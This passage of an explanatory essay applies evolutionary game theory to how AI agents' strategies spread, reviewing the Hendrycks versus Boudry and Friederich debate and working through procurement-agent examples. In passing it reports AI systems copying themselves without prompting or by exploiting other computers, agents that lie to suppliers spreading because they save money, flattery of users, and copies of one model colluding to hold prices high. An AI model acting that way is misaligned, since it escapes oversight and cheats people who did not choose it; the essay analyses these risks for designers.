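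The method depends on the partner trying to earn points, because mutual defection also gives both players the same score. If the partner defects and never learns, a program that enforces equal scores will end up defecting too.

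## How AI systems are selected in practice

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides whether a score changes how an agent plays, how many copies of the agent enter the next phase, or nothing at all. When companies deploy agents, nobody sets such a rule, so we have to find out what makes some strategies more common than others.

### When selection applies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must propagate at different rates. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, developers will build new agents from old ones, and the more useful agents will spread. Later versions can resemble earlier ones without reproduction, as when a developer trains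 a new model from scratch but reuses the data and methods behind a successful one.

Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which contains no biology. Let z be a trait, such as how often an agent cooperates, and let w be the number of successors an agent leaves. Then

average w × change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × change in z from an agent to its successors)

The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures how the trait changes in copying. Suppose 100 firms use bargaining agents. Fifty use an agent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, and fifty use one that cooperates 40 per cent of the time, so the average is 60 per cent. A year later the first agent has 60 customers and the second has 40. This shift alone would raise the average to 64 per cent, but both vendors have also issued an update that makes their agents cooperate 10 percentage points less often,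 so the average is 54 per cent. Selection raised the average by 4 points, and redesign lowered it by 10. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the case without redesign as a benchmark for other kinds of evolution. In that case, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the shares change.

The covariance doesn't show why the first agent gained customers. Its vendor may have bundled it with popular accounting software, in which case cooperation spread without contributing to sales. Hendrycks gives a real example of such an advantage in Microsoft, which required Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. To show that scores in a game drive selection, we need evidence that customers switched because of the scores.

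### Four ways for an agent's behaviour to spread

Several processes could connect a game score to how common a strategy becomes. The paces in the table are rough.

| Process | What carries over | Who decides | Pace | When a game score matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reward | Changes to a model's parameters | The developer, by choosing the reward | Many changes in one training run | When the reward includes it |
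| Replacing a model | Data, design and training methods | The developer | Months | When the developer tests for it |
| Customers' choices | The same agent, in more or fewer copies | Buyers and platforms | Weeks to years | When it affects the buyer's results |
| Copying prompts and designs | Instructions, memory, tools | Anyone with access, or a program | Minutes to months | When copiers look at it |

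Training resembles the learning rules that lead to the replicator equation within a single player. If training includes games against other agents, the choice of reward matters a great deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists as an open question whether rewarding agents for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance. We can work out the answer for tit for tat against constant defection. If the reward is the agent's own total, tit for tat does better when its share exceeds 1/17. If the reward is the agent's margin over its opponent, tit for tat gets 0 against itself and −5 against a defector, while a defector gets 5 and 0. Defecting is then better by 5 points against either opponent, and a learner that follows the replicator equation will learn to defect from any mixed start.

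When a developer replaces a model, people choose its successor. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making varied copies of itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that humans will control reproduction, at least initially, because they allocate computing power and so decide which lineages grow.

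Some of this selection is now automatic. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that the tests are sets of coding problems that people chose. The system meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but no agent in it gains offspring by outscoring another agent in a game. A change that affects how an agent would bargain but not how it codes can drift, much as silent mutants do.

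The link between a program's results and its continued use is more direct when customers choose the program. Many petrol stations in Germany began using pricing algorithms in 2017, and according to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. An owner who sees margins rise has a good reason to keep the program. The drivers who pay the higher margins don't choose it.

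Prompts and agent designs can change fastest. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. A company may also copy a competitor's prompt without changing its model. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages. This is true for whole agents, because sharing mixes their lineages, but sharing may help a single instruction, such as "reject the first offer", to spread faster. Schlag's imitators constantly copy their peers, and their behaviour still follows the replicator equation.

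Speed also depends on the size of the advantage. A variant that leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rival per round of copying takes about 48 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. With a 1 per cent advantage, it takes about 460. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly warns that selection may be slow when the favoured type is rare or its advantage small. Forty-eight rounds take two days if a program copies prompts every hour, but 48 years if customers reconsider once a year, and developers would replace the models many times in that period. Training rewards and developers' tests therefore probably explain more of the behaviour of most current agents than competition between finished products does.

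### Wild or domesticated?

Hendrycks argues that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between countries will weaken the safety measures that might prevent this. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, he expects an agent that must only avoid being caught breaking the law to do better than one that must never break it, because the first has more options.

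The looser agent's advantage depends on the penalty. Suppose an illegal deal gains 50 and the authorities detect one such deal in ten. With a fine of 200, the looser agent gains 50 − 20 = 30 per deal on average. With a fine of 600, it would lose 10 on average, so it should refuse the deal, as the stricter agent does. If it misjudges the risk and accepts, it can expect to do worse than the stricter agent.

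Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what that person wants. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Their logic is right, because we can't predict which traits will spread from Lewontin's conditions alone.

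They don't equate domesticated with safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, but they think competition can reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want to arrive alive, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. This example is reassuring because the person who buys the ticket is also on the plane, but a company that buys a bargaining agent doesn't bargain against it. If a product harms people who don't choose it, the buyer loses nothing unless the law intervenes or the victims refuse to deal.

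In 2026 the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, who had earlier written a book with Maynard Smith, joined the dispute. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from open environments. They find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring because farmers bred for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does. Anyone can also copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, and downstream platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters.

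Boudry answered that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as the history of crops and dogs shows. He added that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters without having become harder to control. The second answer is weaker, because a chess program can only choose moves.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 negotiations. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while customers who run a million negotiations can expect about 100 disasters.

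Müller and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision, which they call "going feral", would be dangerous. But for selection to occur, the copies must also differ in how well they spread, and they must pass those differences on. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying seen so far is not yet a consequence of evolution.

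In a further reply, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry claimed that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. This is too strong for agents that deal with third parties. If customers renew the agent that saves them the most money, and lying to suppliers saves money, then the agent's spread depends on how well it lies, even if the customers don't know about the lying. Boudry could call this breeding for profit and compare it to the design of addictive cigarettes, as he does with engagement, but the lying would still spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and predicts that selection for usefulness will produce flattery of users, not domination. That may be so, but an agent that pleases its user can still cheat third parties.

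Hammond and colleagues ask how strong selection is and what it acts on, which they can do without settling whether it is blind. Its strength depends on how quickly agents learn from successful peers, users adopt or discard agents, and developers replace them. Selection can act on traits that models may have picked up from human writing, such as vengefulness or the habit of treating every deal as a loss for one side. It can also act on abilities nobody asked for, which agents can develop as they adapt to one another, as when programs playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools. For a designer, these questions are more useful than whether the process should be called natural selection.

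### A procurement agent as a single player

Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent orders parts from a supplier's agent. The manufacturer's agent can report faults honestly or invent them to get a discount. The supplier's agent can deliver the promised quality or something worse. Honesty counts as cooperation, the standard points apply, and after each order there is a 0.9 chance of another.

If the manufacturer wants the largest total over the whole relationship, its agent can choose a strategy without reference to a population. It should prefer tit for tat to constant defection if it thinks there is more than a 1/17 chance that the supplier's agent plays tit for tat.

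Now suppose the objective counts only savings up to the end of the quarter. Every quarter then has a last order, and the buyer's agent can add 2 points to its record by inventing a fault in that order. The supplier's agent retaliates in the next quarter, when the loss no longer counts. Even if the buyer's agent accepts the retaliation and then cooperates again, the manufacturer can expect only 29.3 points from that order onwards instead of 30. If the supplier's designer also knows about the deadline, backward induction can start from the last order.

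A designer should therefore check whether the objective includes the value of later orders. She should also check whether the agent pursues the objective at all, since Payne and Alloui-Cros's models behaved very differently under the same instructions. One easy test is to multiply all the sums of money by ten, which shouldn't change the agent's choices. She should also vary the opponents, because Hammond and colleagues warn that training a negotiating agent against too few kinds of opponent can make it catastrophically overconfident.

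### The same model on both sides

The supplier's agent may run on the same model as the buyer's. Hammond and colleagues note that two very similar agents might each reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate even in a single deal. The manufacturer shouldn't count on this, because the two copies have different owners and probably different instructions.

The model's developer is in another position. Suppose that its model runs a share s of the agents on both sides of a market for one-off deals, that agents meet at random, and that all of them cooperate. If an update makes the model defect, its agents will average

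5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s

This is less than their previous 3 if s is more than 1/2, so a developer with most of the market has a reason to keep its agents honest. But a single manufacturer that changes only its own agent's instructions gets 5 instead of 3, whatever s is. A strategy's score against itself therefore matters to whoever can change many agents at once.

Cooperation between copies can also cost the manufacturer money. Suppose three suppliers use copies of one model, a part costs each of them 10 to make, and the manufacturer will pay up to 16. It buys from the cheapest supplier and divides the order equally if they tie. If all three quote 16, each earns 2 per order, or 20 on average over all orders if the chance of another order is always 0.9. A supplier that quotes slightly less earns almost 6 once, and then nothing if the others respond by quoting 10 from then on. The high price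 is an equilibrium if the chance of another order is at least 2/3. The manufacturer could combine every four orders into one, which lowers that chance to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and makes undercutting worthwhile.

The designer should find out which models the suppliers use, then run some trial auctions with copies of one model and others with a mixture of models. If prices are higher with copies, she should look for opening moves that work as a signal, like the handshakes that Knight and colleagues found. She should also test the buyer's agent against a copy instructed to exploit it.

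### A product that customers keep or drop

Manufacturers may also keep or drop procurement agents based on the agents' results. Selection then acts on the product, and its effect depends heavily on how manufacturers compare those results.

Suppose that 30 per cent of suppliers' agents play tit for tat and the rest always defect, that each manufacturer has one supplier, and that every contract runs for ten orders. A procurement agent that plays tit for tat earns 30 points from a supplier that does the same and 9 from one that always defects, averaging 15.3. An agent that always defects earns 14 and 10, averaging 11.2. But when two manufacturers with different agents compare their totals, the one whose agent plays tit for tat has the lower total 70 per cent of the time. If each manufacturer copies anyone who did better, constant defection spreads, although it earns 4.1 points less on average.

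The result reverses if each manufacturer has five suppliers and compares its total across all of them. Tit for tat then scores lower in only about 17 per cent of comparisons, because a manufacturer needs only one or two reciprocating suppliers to score higher. Tit for tat also spreads when each manufacturer has one supplier, if manufacturers switch strategies with a probability proportional to the difference in points.

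A designer who wants to know what selection will favour should therefore check how many suppliers the customers' review covers, whether it runs long enough for retaliation to show up, and whether it measures the manufacturer's own savings or its margin over the supplier. A review based on margins favours constant defection, just as a training reward based on margins does. Suppliers form a separate population and may change their agents in response, so a procurement agent that does well this year may face different opponents next year.

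She also needs to know what changed between versions. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools and model updates. With these records, she can separate the two terms of the Price equation. If procurement agents have become more aggressive, customers may have dropped the less aggressive ones, or the vendor may have rewritten the instructions for all of them.
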